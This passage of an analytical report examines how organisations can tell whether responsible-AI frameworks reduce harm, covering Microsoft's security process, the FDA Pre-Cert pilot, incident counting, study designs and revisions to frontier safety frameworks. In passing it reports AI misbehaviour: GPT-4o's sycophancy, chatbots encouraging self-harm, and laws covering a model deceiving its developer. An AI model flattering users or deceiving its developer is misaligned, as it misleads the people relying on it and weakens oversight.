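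Microsoft reported large drops in publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Windows Vista, the first version of Windows to go through the full process, had 66 in its first year, 45 per cent fewer than the 119 in the first year of its predecessor, Windows XP. For SQL Server, a database product, the number disclosed in the first three years fell by 91 per cent, from 34 for the 2000 version to 3 for the 2005 version.

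These are before-and-after comparisons by the company that designed the process, and they have no control group. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws there are. Products also changed in many other ways between versions. Even so, the process probably deserves a good part of the credit, because some of its steps prevent flaws directly. For example, if developers stop using a function that lets attackers overwrite memory, new code won't have the flaws that function caused.

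Nearly twenty years after the Lifecycle became mandatory, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into Microsoft's cloud email service. They accessed the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government and private-sector experts, investigated the breach. Its 2024 *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

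The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Anyone with such a key can forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft used to replace these keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after a replacement contributed to a major outage, and it had no automatic system to take over. The Board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. When the Board published its report, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

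The stolen key was for consumer accounts and should not have opened government mailboxes. According to Microsoft's investigation, the email system's developers assumed that a shared software library fully checked each token, and did not add the missing check. Each piece of software did roughly what its developers expected, as Copilot and the audit log may have done in the earlier example. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs it had paid extra for.

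The Security Development Lifecycle mainly governs how teams build products. Much of the Board's criticism concerned how Microsoft managed its keys, monitored its systems and set its priorities, so it isn't fair evidence that the Lifecycle doesn't work. Nobody knows how many other intrusions the Lifecycle has prevented. But the falling vulnerability counts did not mean that Microsoft's email was secure. They counted flaws in each product separately, and a single key exposed otherwise unrelated organisations that used Microsoft's email.

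### The FDA's attempt to certify the company

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot programme to explore a question very close to this report's, which was whether it could appraise a company once and then rely on that appraisal to shorten or even replace some reviews of the company's products. The agency normally reviews medical devices one at a time, including software such as an app that helps to diagnose a disease, and this is slow for products that are updated every few weeks.

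Nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, took part in the pilot described in the FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). FDA staff appraised companies through visits and remote meetings, covering 12 areas that included leadership, risk management, testing and maintenance. They interviewed employees ranging from security engineers to customer service staff. They also collected 250 possible indicators and measures and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (returning to an earlier version after a bad update).

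The FDA distinguished between levels of maturity. At the lowest, a company could show that it followed its documented procedures. At a higher level, it could point to specific times when its data had led it to make a device safer. The agency learned more from indicators of whether a process was working than from the written procedures alone. An AI company could apply the same test by asking each team for a change it made to a product because of a review finding.

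In an early test in 2019, FDA staff went back to software the agency had already reviewed to see whether an appraisal of the company, plus a shorter review of the product, would have given them enough information for a decision. The agency's update that year suggested that it generally would. Reviewers could work with either a plain statement that the company had passed, if they did not have to look any further, or a detailed report that they could examine for the device in question. But a summary in between raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves.

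The test could show whether reviewers had enough information to reach a decision, but not whether patients would be safer, because the FDA did not compare harm from devices approved in the two ways. Every device in the pilot still went through the normal review. One of the agency's premises was that consistent and rigorous processes produce safe software, and it did not design the pilot to prove this.

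### Legal obstacles and missing evidence

The FDA ended the pilot in 2022, concluding that the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers. Supporters of certifying companies could reasonably say that the law stopped the experiment before it had a fair chance. The legal obstacles were certainly severe:

- A federal law on paperwork makes it harder for agencies to put the same questions to ten or more organisations, so the FDA stopped at nine.
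- The agency could use the new approach only for De Novo devices, which are new types of device with low to moderate risk, and few were available.
- Any special rules for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies that the FDA had never appraised.
- The FDA could not require participants to provide extra information, although they volunteered a good deal.

Congress could remove these obstacles, but other problems would remain. The FDA set no criteria before the first appraisals because it did not want to restrict the design too early, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. Companies also worked so differently that the agency struggled to combine their information into a consistent, repeatable method. It thought that clearer criteria and specially trained appraisal teams could help. Companies face the same problems of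 judgement when different reviewers apply the same AI process.

Most importantly, the FDA found that appraising the company would not be enough to replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were particularly valuable for riskier and newer devices. Even for low-risk devices, it needed to do more work to determine which, if any, could go to market based on an appraisal alone.

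Suppose a company with excellent engineers makes one app that reminds patients to take their tablets and another that judges from a photograph whether a mole might be cancerous. An appraisal of the company can establish that it tests its code, tracks complaints and can quickly withdraw a bad update, which is useful for both apps. But it can't establish whether the second app recognises cancer on dark skin. That requires testing the app on photographs of dark skin, and a new law would not change this.

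The FDA still thought that a good appraisal could reduce the number of individual reviews and let the rest focus on evidence specific to the product, such as its clinical results. This would save a company with thousands of AI releases a lot of review work. But nine volunteers, several of them large and well-resourced companies, are a poor guide to how an average developer would perform.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

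Standard processes worked best when they contained steps already known to prevent harm. Doctors knew that antibiotics given shortly before an operation prevent infections, and the checklist made teams more likely to give them at the right time. Local effort also mattered. The eight hospitals knew their own weaknesses and had somebody in charge of fixing them, whereas in Ontario a government requirement produced excellent compliance figures but little measurable benefit.

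Safety measures are in some ways easier to apply, update and monitor in AI products than in operating theatres. A tired surgeon can skip an item on a checklist, but once a chatbot has a filter for personal data, the filter runs on every reply. An engineer can update that filter for every customer overnight, while a hospital has to persuade each surgeon to change. Companies can also record every conversation, which makes some failures easier to find than an infection that develops after the patient has gone home.

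Other differences make the comparison less favourable. Few of the steps AI teams use have as much evidence behind them as giving antibiotics before surgery, and a step that works on this year's models may not work on next year's. Hospitals can count deaths and factories the days lost to injury, but companies have no comparable count for bad advice from a chatbot. A surgical team's lapse usually harms one patient, whereas a flaw in a shared model or filter can affect every product that uses it, as the stolen key did at Microsoft.

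AI products also vary more than operations do across hospitals. Surgeons in Toronto and Manila work on much the same anatomy, so one checklist can serve both hospitals. A company's AI releases might include a meeting summariser, a picture generator and a medical chatbot, which differ about as much as the devices in the FDA's pilot. The surgical evidence therefore supports giving all of them the same protection against shared hazards, such as leaking personal data. For hazards specific to the medical chatbot, such as missing the signs of a blood clot, the FDA's experience is the better guide, and the company needs to test the chatbot itself.

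## How can an organisation tell whether its AI framework reduces harm?

To find out whether its framework reduces harm, an organisation has to compare the harm its products do with the harm they would have done under a different process, or under none. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the organisation has to estimate it from similar products or an earlier period. It also has to decide what to count as harm.

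### Activity, safeguards and harm

A company can measure what its staff did, how well its safeguards worked, or how much harm reached people. The table gives an example of each for the electricity chatbot.

| Type of measure | Example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Share of chatbots with a completed impact assessment | Staff carried out the step |
| Safeguard performance | Share of test messages about medical equipment that reach a human agent | The handover rule works on those messages |
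| Harm | Customers injured after wrong power-cut advice, per million conversations | Few people get hurt |

Activity is the easiest thing to measure, and companies increasingly reward it. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that some managers now judge employees partly on the quality of their documentation. Activity measures can't show that harm has fallen, but if it hasn't, they help the company decide whether to enforce its steps better or change them.

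Safeguard performance is a closer measure of harm, but somebody has to decide what score is good enough. According to *Measuring What Matters* (2025), existing measures for AI ethics concentrate on a few principles and well-known hazards, and lack clear criteria for what level indicates a problem. For example, if the handover rule catches 97 per cent of messages about medical equipment, and 30,000 conversations a year involve somebody who depends on such equipment, the rule still misses 900 of them.

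The only direct way to tell whether a framework reduces harm is to measure harm. Data on harm is also the hardest to collect, because the company may never hear about an injury.

### Why incident counts mislead

Suppose a company introduces a new process, and the number of people its products harm falls from 100 a year to 75. The process includes better monitoring, so the company now detects 60 per cent of harms instead of 30 per cent.

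| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that occurred | 100 | 75 | Down 25% |
| Share that the company detected | 30% | 60% | Doubled |
| Incidents that the company recorded | 30 | 45 | Up 50% |

A manager who sees only the last row will think the new process has made the products more dangerous. The opposite mistake is worse. If harms rise from 100 to 120 while detection falls from 60 to 40 per cent, recorded incidents drop from 60 to 48, and the manager will probably think the products have become safer. Detection could easily fall like this if teams lose bonuses for reporting incidents.

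Changes in use distort the count as well. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes how much people use a system, how often use leads to harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it. In other words:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share detected

They apply this to conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, counting a response as bad if it encouraged these or failed to discourage them. They estimate that the number of such conversations tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while the number of bad responses rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations with a bad response therefore fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

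These estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other companies' chatbots resembled ChatGPT, for which OpenAI had published some figures. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 59 per cent probability that exposure had risen while harm per use had fallen, and a 10 per cent probability that both had risen. The remaining results were unclear. A bad response is also a failed safeguard, not necessarily an injury, and nobody knows how many of these users went on to hurt themselves.

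The trend in news reports was different. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers used an AI model to estimate how many harms those entries described, and the total rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that described general patterns rather than single events.

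A company can estimate how many incidents it misses if it has two independent ways of finding them. Suppose its automated monitors find 60 incidents in a year and customers report 50, with 30 incidents on both lists. The monitors caught 30 of the 50 that customers reported, or 60 per cent. If they caught the same share of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.6, or 100. The two lists together contain 80, so the company has missed about 20.

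A company can estimate how many AI incidents occurred by comparing the list customers reported with the list its monitors detected, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will usually be too low, because customers and monitors both spot obvious failures easily, but both may miss a plausible piece of bad medical advice. The company still needs both lists. In one analysis of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

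### What counts as an incident?

Suppose the chatbot tells a customer on a ventilator to wait for the power to come back, and a neighbour arrives with a battery just in time. This would qualify for the AI Incident Database, which covers near misses, and could qualify for the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, if the story became public. It would not be an incident under the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm, or a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, which requires a death, serious harm to health or something comparably grave.

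Sidhu and colleagues compare these definitions with California's SB 53, which is mainly about catastrophic risks and frontier models that cause death or injury. The law probably wouldn't cover even a death caused by the electricity chatbot. But it covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody gets hurt. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

A company that switched from the AI Incident Database's definition to the OECD's could therefore report a large fall in incidents without changing a single product. It could also greatly change the total by changing how it counts repeated failures. If the chatbot gives the same wrong advice to 30 customers in one storm, that could count as one incident or 30. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an unsolved problem for the field. A single company can record both numbers, since engineers need to know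 how many faults there are and the public cares more about how many people they affected.

The company then has to use the same definition throughout the comparison. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template, which is to count how many harmful events occur in a given period among a given group exposed to a given risk. For the chatbot, the company might look at conversations during a power cut in which a customer mentions medical equipment, and count how many per year include wrong advice from the chatbot. Two analysts with access to the same conversations should get similar counts.

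Companies also have a legal reason not to record harm. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped that companies and governments would share their own records. After eight years, this has not happened as he hoped, partly because a company's honest account of a failure can become evidence against it in court (McGregor, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, 2026). Many companies instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports.

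McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This might well make products safer. But if a company keeps the requirement ("recognise the phrase 'breathing machine'") and no record of what happened to the customer, it can't later count how many customers were harmed.

### Designs that could show an effect

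Even a perfect count of harm can't show what caused a change. If harm per use falls by 30 per cent in the year after a company adopts a framework, the cause might be the framework or a better underlying model. A large AI company can rule out alternative explanations more reliably than the OHSAS 18001 study could, because it decides which of its divisions adopts the process first.

Suppose the company has three divisions, which start using the framework in random order, like the groups in the Norwegian checklist trial. The figures are invented and show harmful replies per million conversations.

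| | First half-year | Second half-year | Third half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division A | 20 | 14 (with process) | 13 (with process) |
| Division B | 30 | 27 | 19 (with process) |
| Division C | 25 | 23 | 21 |

Division A's rate fell by 30 per cent when it adopted the process, but the combined rate of the other two divisions also fell by 9 per cent over the same period, perhaps because all three use the same model and its developer improved it. Relative to the other divisions, A's rate fell by about 23 per cent (0.70 / 0.91 ≈ 0.77). The same thing happened when Division B adopted the process six months later, which makes a coincidence less likely. Division C can adopt it next, so no division has to go without the process permanently.

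With only three divisions, one new manager could upset the comparison. Lessons also spread between divisions. If Division A improves a filter that everybody uses, harm falls in B and C as well, and the company will underestimate the benefit. The people who measure harm should belong to none of the divisions and search equally hard in all of them, because better detection in Division A could hide its improvement, as it did in the earlier example.

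A company can test whether deeper reviews reduce harm by giving them to a random selection of products that would not normally get them. Withholding a deeper review from a product such as a medical chatbot would be hard to justify. If the company has 2,000 releases on the lighter route, it could pick 400 at random for a deeper review and compare their later harm with that of the other 1,600. Random selection doesn't depend on how careful a team is, so any difference is due to the review or to chance. The result would apply only to ordinary products. For riskier ones, the company could compare releases that only just qualified for the deeper review with those that only just missed it, since the two groups should be very similar.

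Planting faults is a quicker test. The company puts a known fault in each of 50 product files and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work without saying which files have been altered. If the reviewers catch 35, their detection rate is 70 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 81 per cent. Someone has to keep a list of the faults and make sure that none reaches a customer.

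The company can test its monitoring in the same way, by adding invented bad conversations to the ones that staff and software check. The share they catch gives the detection rate, which the company can use to correct its incident counts. In the earlier example, 30 recorded incidents at 30 per cent detection become 100, and 45 at 60 per cent become 75, so incidents fell even though the recorded number rose. But people can plant only the faults they think of, so this test would not have exposed the chatbot's memory hazard.

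A second reviewer who examines a random sample of approved products, without knowing what the first reviewer decided, can find faults that nobody planted. Anyone who judges whether a complaint describes real harm should also not know which division the product came from. Otherwise, a manager who argued for the new process may sincerely read an ambiguous complaint from Division A as a misunderstanding and an identical one from Division C as an injury.

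To find out whether a process makes products more alike, the company has to compare harm per use across products and allow for luck. Suppose ten equally used chatbots average nine incidents each. Even if all ten are equally safe, chance alone will produce a standard deviation of about three, so one chatbot might well have five incidents and another 13. For independent events like these, chance produces a variance (the square of the standard deviation) equal to the average. Therefore:

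variance from real differences = observed variance − average count

If the observed variance is 45, real differences between products account for 36 of it, a standard deviation of six incidents. If the company adopts the process and the observed variance falls to 13 with the same average, real differences account for only four, a standard deviation of two. The products have become much more alike, although the company would want more than ten products before relying on these figures.

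Whatever the study design, the company should write down in advance which harms it will count, including any that the process itself could cause. For example, if the chatbot sends more callers to human agents, the company should measure how long callers wait. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting every harm for each group, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. If a company checks 20 measures and reports only the one that improved, that improvement is probably due to chance.

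### How much data does it take?

Suppose two groups of products get equal use, but only one has the new process. If the comparison group, without the process, has N incidents and the process reduces incidents by a fraction f, the company should see about fN fewer incidents in the group with the process. If incidents are independent, the random variation in that difference has a standard deviation of √((2 − f)N).

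Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80 per cent power, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Both conditions hold if the expected difference is 2.8 times its standard deviation, so the comparison group needs

N = 2.8² × (2 − f) / f²

For a 20 per cent fall, this is 7.84 × 1.8 / 0.04, or roughly 350 incidents.

| Real fall in incidents | Incidents needed in the comparison group |
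|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 |
| 30% | About 150 |
| 20% | About 350 |
| 10% | About 1,500 |

Most of the better estimates put the benefit of workplace safety certificates at between 10 and 30 per cent. A company that hopes for a similar benefit from its AI framework should expect to need hundreds of incidents to detect it. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, 350 incidents would take 35 million conversations, or nearly 12 years at three million a year. Even Microsoft, with about 80 cases of "AI-derived harm" in 2025, would need almost nine years to record 350 in each group if it split its products into two equal groups.

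The company needs more incidents when several come from the same fault. If each fault causes ten incidents, the incidents are not independent, and the company needs about 3,500 of them to compare 350 faults. If one storm produces 200 complaints about the same filter, those complaints are very little evidence of whether the process works.

When there are too few incidents to compare, a company can easily dismiss a good process. If the comparison group has only 50 incidents, the chance of detecting a real 20 per cent fall is about 18 per cent. A manager who then reports "no significant effect" would be technically correct, but colleagues would probably take it to mean that the process doesn't work.

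Counting wrong answers is more practical than counting injuries, because wrong answers are more common. If one reply in 1,000 is wrong, a company needs to check about 350,000 conversations in each group, which an AI grader can do if people check its work. But this assumes that reducing wrong answers also reduces injuries, and in the Alberta study even two measures of workplace injury fell by very different amounts. An AI company could use wrong answers to get a fairly quick result, then track injuries for longer to see whether they change in the same direction.

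### What researchers know about AI frameworks so far

No published study seems to compare harm to users with and without a responsible-AI process at real companies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the second *International AI Safety Report* that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited". They write that the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how much current practices reduce risk or how consistently companies apply them. They also consider the effectiveness of the leading developers' safety frameworks uncertain, and think it is too early to judge how laws such as SB 53 will affect outcomes.

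Research on companies' practices has mostly asked staff about their work. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only two included controlled experiments. The review covered only studies involving people who work in the industry, so it would have left out an analysis based purely on harm data. Still, two such studies in more than six years is very few for a field that gives companies so much advice.

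Studies that test responsible-AI tools may overestimate how well the tools work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer for these studies. A checklist that works well for them may do nothing for an engineer who thinks it is a waste of time, even though that engineer's product may need it most.

#### Evidence from incident databases

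For *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 out of 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and other less relevant cases. They used software to search the reports for keywords and other signs that the organisation had followed rules such as those in the AI Act. In 77.1 per cent of the incidents, the software found no evidence of the post-release monitoring that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

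The 77.1 per cent figure may overstate how many organisations had no monitoring, because the database consists largely of news reports, and a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe how the software company monitored its product. Evidence of a data-protection impact assessment was missing from 99.6 per cent of the incidents, but companies seldom publish these assessments. The European Union adopted the AI Act only in 2024, so many of these organisations could not have been breaking it.

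Mumtaz and colleagues accept that missing documents may reflect poor reporting rather than poor practice, and argue that either one weakens public accountability. That is reasonable, since outsiders can't check monitoring that isn't publicly documented. But their finding is about public records, and they sometimes go beyond this by describing the incidents as "non-compliant".

Their most striking comparison has a similar problem. Organisations discovered only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring, and 87.5 per cent of those at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3 per cent of the incidents that outsiders discovered. But the software treated how an incident was discovered as one sign of monitoring, so the method itself produces much of the gap. The researchers add that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that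 many incidents they catch early probably never become public.

Even perfect information about these 480 failures could not show whether monitoring prevents harm, because the sample contains no products that worked safely. The next table shows three invented industries, each with 1,000 products and 100 failures, 77 of them in products without monitoring.

| | Products without monitoring | Their failure rate | Products with monitoring | Their failure rate |
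|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry 1 | 500 | 15.4% | 500 | 4.6% |
| Industry 2 | 770 | 10% | 230 | 10% |
| Industry 3 | 900 | 8.6% | 100 | 23% |

In the first industry, monitored products fail much less often. In the second, monitoring makes no difference, and in the third, monitored products fail more often, perhaps because companies monitor only their most dangerous ones. A researcher who saw only the 100 failures could not tell the three industries apart.

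A larger collection of incidents would have the same limitation. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three databases and classified what organisations and others reportedly did after each failure, from repairs and lawsuits to denial. They state that a reported response may never have happened, and that their classification can't show whether it reduced harm. For example, a database can record a company's announcement that it has added a filter, but someone still has to test the filter to find out whether it works.

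Incident databases are more useful for finding hazards than for measuring how often failures happen. A team building a health chatbot can read about earlier failures and add them to its own tests, even though nobody knows the failure rate.

#### A simulated test of the NIST framework

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, used a simulation to test whether NIST's framework leads to useful action. They had the AI model GPT-5.5 play four employees of a lender, namely a senior executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system. Each employee dealt with three problems, such as signs of discrimination in lending. The lender used either a conventional model that scores loan applicants or an AI assistant that helps staff assess them. GPT-5.5 responded five times to each combination of employee, problem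 and system, and an AI scorer marked the 120 responses.

All 120 showed a good understanding of the role and turned the framework into suitable local tasks. Only 57 got full credit for turning those tasks into something that other levels of the organisation could use and somebody with authority could act on. Of those 57, just 22 also got full credit for plausibly reducing risk. None of the other 63 did, partly because the scoring rules made risk reduction depend on the earlier step.

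The results varied greatly with rank. All 30 of the senior executive's responses got full credit for connecting the work to decisions, compared with 3 of the system owner's 30. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to authority rather than better reasoning, since the owner may notice a problem first but can't stop the system. On risk reduction, 17 of the 60 responses about the scoring model got full credit, compared with 5 of the 60 about the assistant. A scoring model has thresholds and error rates that somebody can adjust, whereas much of the assistant's risk comes from how staff rely on it.

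The researchers did not observe real lenders or borrowers. To get full credit for reducing risk, a response had to describe a believable way of doing so, which is much easier than reducing the risk. The researchers limit their claims to the scored responses, so 22 out of 57 is not an estimate of how often the framework works.

Their explanation is plausible, though, and a company can check it with little effort by listing every problem its system owners raised last year and counting how many led to a product change. If owners raised 60 problems and managers acted on four, the company should probably give the owners more authority before it adds another form.

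#### What companies say about their own programmes

Surveys of companies give the most positive results. In early 2023, researchers at Ohio State University emailed data governance officials at US companies and received 75 completed responses, mostly from large firms. *Responsible AI practices help companies create value* (Grabmeier, 2024) reports that nearly 40 per cent of respondents said their company got "a lot" or "a great deal" of value from managing AI responsibly, and nobody said it got none. Respondents ranked product quality as the area that benefited most.

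The survey answers are opinions from people whose jobs often involve the programmes they were judging. Few people who received the survey answered it, and those with a successful programme may have been more willing to reply. "Value" can also mean things other than reduced harm, such as winning a contract. The answers help explain why companies keep their programmes, but someone at a company whose process prevented no injuries could honestly have given the same answers.

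#### An experiment that companies could copy

Medical researchers have used harm as the outcome of a randomised AI experiment. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a study of how help from an AI system changed the potential harm in decisions made by 101 doctors, who each worked through six cases. The rating scale covered both harmful actions and failures to take necessary ones. The study tested a tool, not a company's safety process, and its measure of harm was a judgement about written cases.

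A company could run much the same experiment on its reviewers. It would give 100 reviewers six product files each, with known faults of varying severity, and randomly assign half of the reviewers to use the company's framework and half to rely on their own judgement. It would then count how many dangerous products each group approved. The company could have a result within weeks but would still need to follow real customers to learn whether the faults its reviewers caught were the ones that would have hurt people.

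## Should the process stay fixed, change, or give way to evidence about each product?

If a company ran that experiment and found that its reviewers still approved a third of the dangerous products, it would want to rewrite its framework. The rewrite might solve the problem, but it might also remove a step that was delaying a launch, and it would make next year's results harder to compare with this year's. The company could instead keep the framework as it is and ask teams for direct evidence that their products are safe, but this would take far more expert time.

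### Reasons to leave the rules alone

Suppose 90 per cent of the software company's chatbots passed its safety test last year and 80 per cent passed this year. If the test is the same, the chatbots have probably got worse. If the company added 500 harder conversations to the test in January, nobody can tell whether the chatbots got worse or the test got harder to pass. The company can recover the comparison by running the old test alongside the new one for a while. If 95 per cent of this year's chatbots pass the old test, they have probably improved and the new test is harder. But this means testing every chatbot twice, and a company that rewrites its tests every few months will rarely do that.

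A company that can't change a rule can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. A year later Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. This reason is sensible, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability. But a company that just wanted to test less often could have given the same reason, so when a rule can change, outsiders have to guess at the motive.

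A fixed rule can't deal with a hazard that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not check for sycophancy, so following them more strictly would not have revealed it.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated this problem precisely in 1956. He was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety sets a limit on how well a regulator with few responses can deal with many disturbances. By "variety" he meant the number of different states something can be in.

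Suppose the voltage on a power line can drift by any whole number of volts from −4 to +4, which makes nine possible drifts. The regulator can add 3 volts, do nothing, or subtract 3 volts.

| Drift | Best setting | Voltage error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −4, −3 or −2 | Add 3 | −1, 0 or +1 |
| −1, 0 or +1 | Do nothing | −1, 0 or +1 |
| +2, +3 or +4 | Subtract 3 | −1, 0 or +1 |

The regulator reduces nine possible errors to three, and no cleverer use of the same settings could reduce them to two. With nine drifts and three settings, at least three drifts have to share a setting, and those three will end in different places. In general:

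number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

To hold the voltage exactly steady, the regulator would need nine settings.

For an AI company, the disturbances are hazards and the responses are safeguards. When the company moves from chatbots to agents that remember their users and spend money, it faces more hazards. If it keeps the same safeguards, more of those hazards will probably go unblocked.

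The law applies only when the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. Some safeguards produce the same outcome whatever the disturbance. For example, switching off the electricity chatbot stops it from giving bad advice of any kind, though it also stops the good advice.

A fixed step can also draw on varied knowledge. The instruction "Have a specialist in the product's field try to make it cause harm" could stay unchanged for ten years and still lead a doctor to test a medical chatbot and a child-protection expert to test a picture generator. Ashby's law is therefore a stronger argument against fixed safeguards and pass marks than against fixed steps.

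### How Microsoft rebuilt its Standard

Microsoft revised its Responsible AI Standard in 2022, three years after the first version, and then began adding to it more often. In 2023 it wrote requirements for generative AI. In 2024 and 2025 it added guidance on memory, systems that combine text with images or sound, agents that operate a computer, and more autonomous agents. It also wrote a separate framework for its most advanced models. A team building an agent with memory would have had several documents to consult.

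Microsoft rewrote the whole Standard over the past year, with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams taking part. The company explains that "governance cannot remain static" while AI's abilities, its uses and society's expectations are changing. Laws are changing too, and Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted or proposed ones.

The new Standard has a chapter for teams that develop AI and, for the first time, one for teams that deploy other companies' AI. In the developer chapter, core requirements apply to every model, platform service or application, while scenario requirements apply only in certain cases. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes the scenario requirements as the part that can evolve as capabilities and risks change.

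The Sensitive Interactions Policy is one set of scenario requirements, for products that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users between sessions. Teams have to prevent the system from behaving too much like a person and help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. These requirements would be pointless for a tool that summarises meetings. When Microsoft learns something new about companion chatbots, it can tighten the policy without changing the summariser team's requirements, and it can still compare all its products on the core requirements.

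This is a good answer to Ashby's problem, but nobody can write a requirement for a scenario until someone has recognised it, so the first products of a new kind may get only the core requirements. Microsoft also plans to update the Standard regularly. If the updates change the core requirements, the company will need to record when they changed, or its comparisons over time will be misleading.

### Rewriting promises about the most dangerous models

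The leading developers have revised their frontier safety frameworks too, and the different versions are public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its ninth version in less than three years. OpenAI published a draft Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a revised one in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The table shows some of the main changes.

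| Company | Added or tightened | Dropped, loosened or made conditional | Reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public risk reports every three to six months; published safety goals; outside review of some reports | Promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever competitors do | A careful developer that pauses alone may leave the least careful to set the pace |
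| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reports on safeguards as well as on dangerous abilities | Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk; requirements may change if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Other company policies deal with persuasion; competitors can change the overall level of risk |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Recommended security levels; a threshold for harmful manipulation; safety cases for some internal uses | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | The measures protect society only if all the relevant developers take them |

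OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion about five months before Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a closely related danger. Both companies were updating their frameworks in response to what they had learned, so companies that are willing to revise their frameworks won't necessarily converge on the same protections.

All three companies now make some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's argument for this has some merit, because the public faces the combined risk from every developer. But each company can use the same argument, and if they all do, each will be waiting for the others to act.

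Anthropic's change was the most controversial. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although it was easy to think the company had bound itself. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

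GovAI is probably right about honesty. But a promise a company can rewrite still has some value, because rewriting it is embarrassing and the company has to explain itself. Anthropic's new safety goals are not "hard commitments", so missing one will be less embarrassing than breaking the old promise would have been. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but it admits it will often lack the information to tell.

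Small revisions can matter as well. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, and called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model placed under that standard. The timing doesn't prove that the launch caused the change. Readers could notice the timing only because Anthropic dates its revisions and publishes the differences between versions.

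Anthropic offers no guarantee in any version of the policy. On chemical and biological weapons, it expects to meet the criteria it recommends for the whole industry, but adds that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". It has also stopped building its recommendations around fixed levels of safeguards, because it can't specify in advance which tests a future model will need. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and accepts that they may have very different ideas of a good argument.

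### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Offshore oil companies in Britain have had to write them since the early 1990s. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that operators make a case for each installation instead of relying on compliance with detailed rules.

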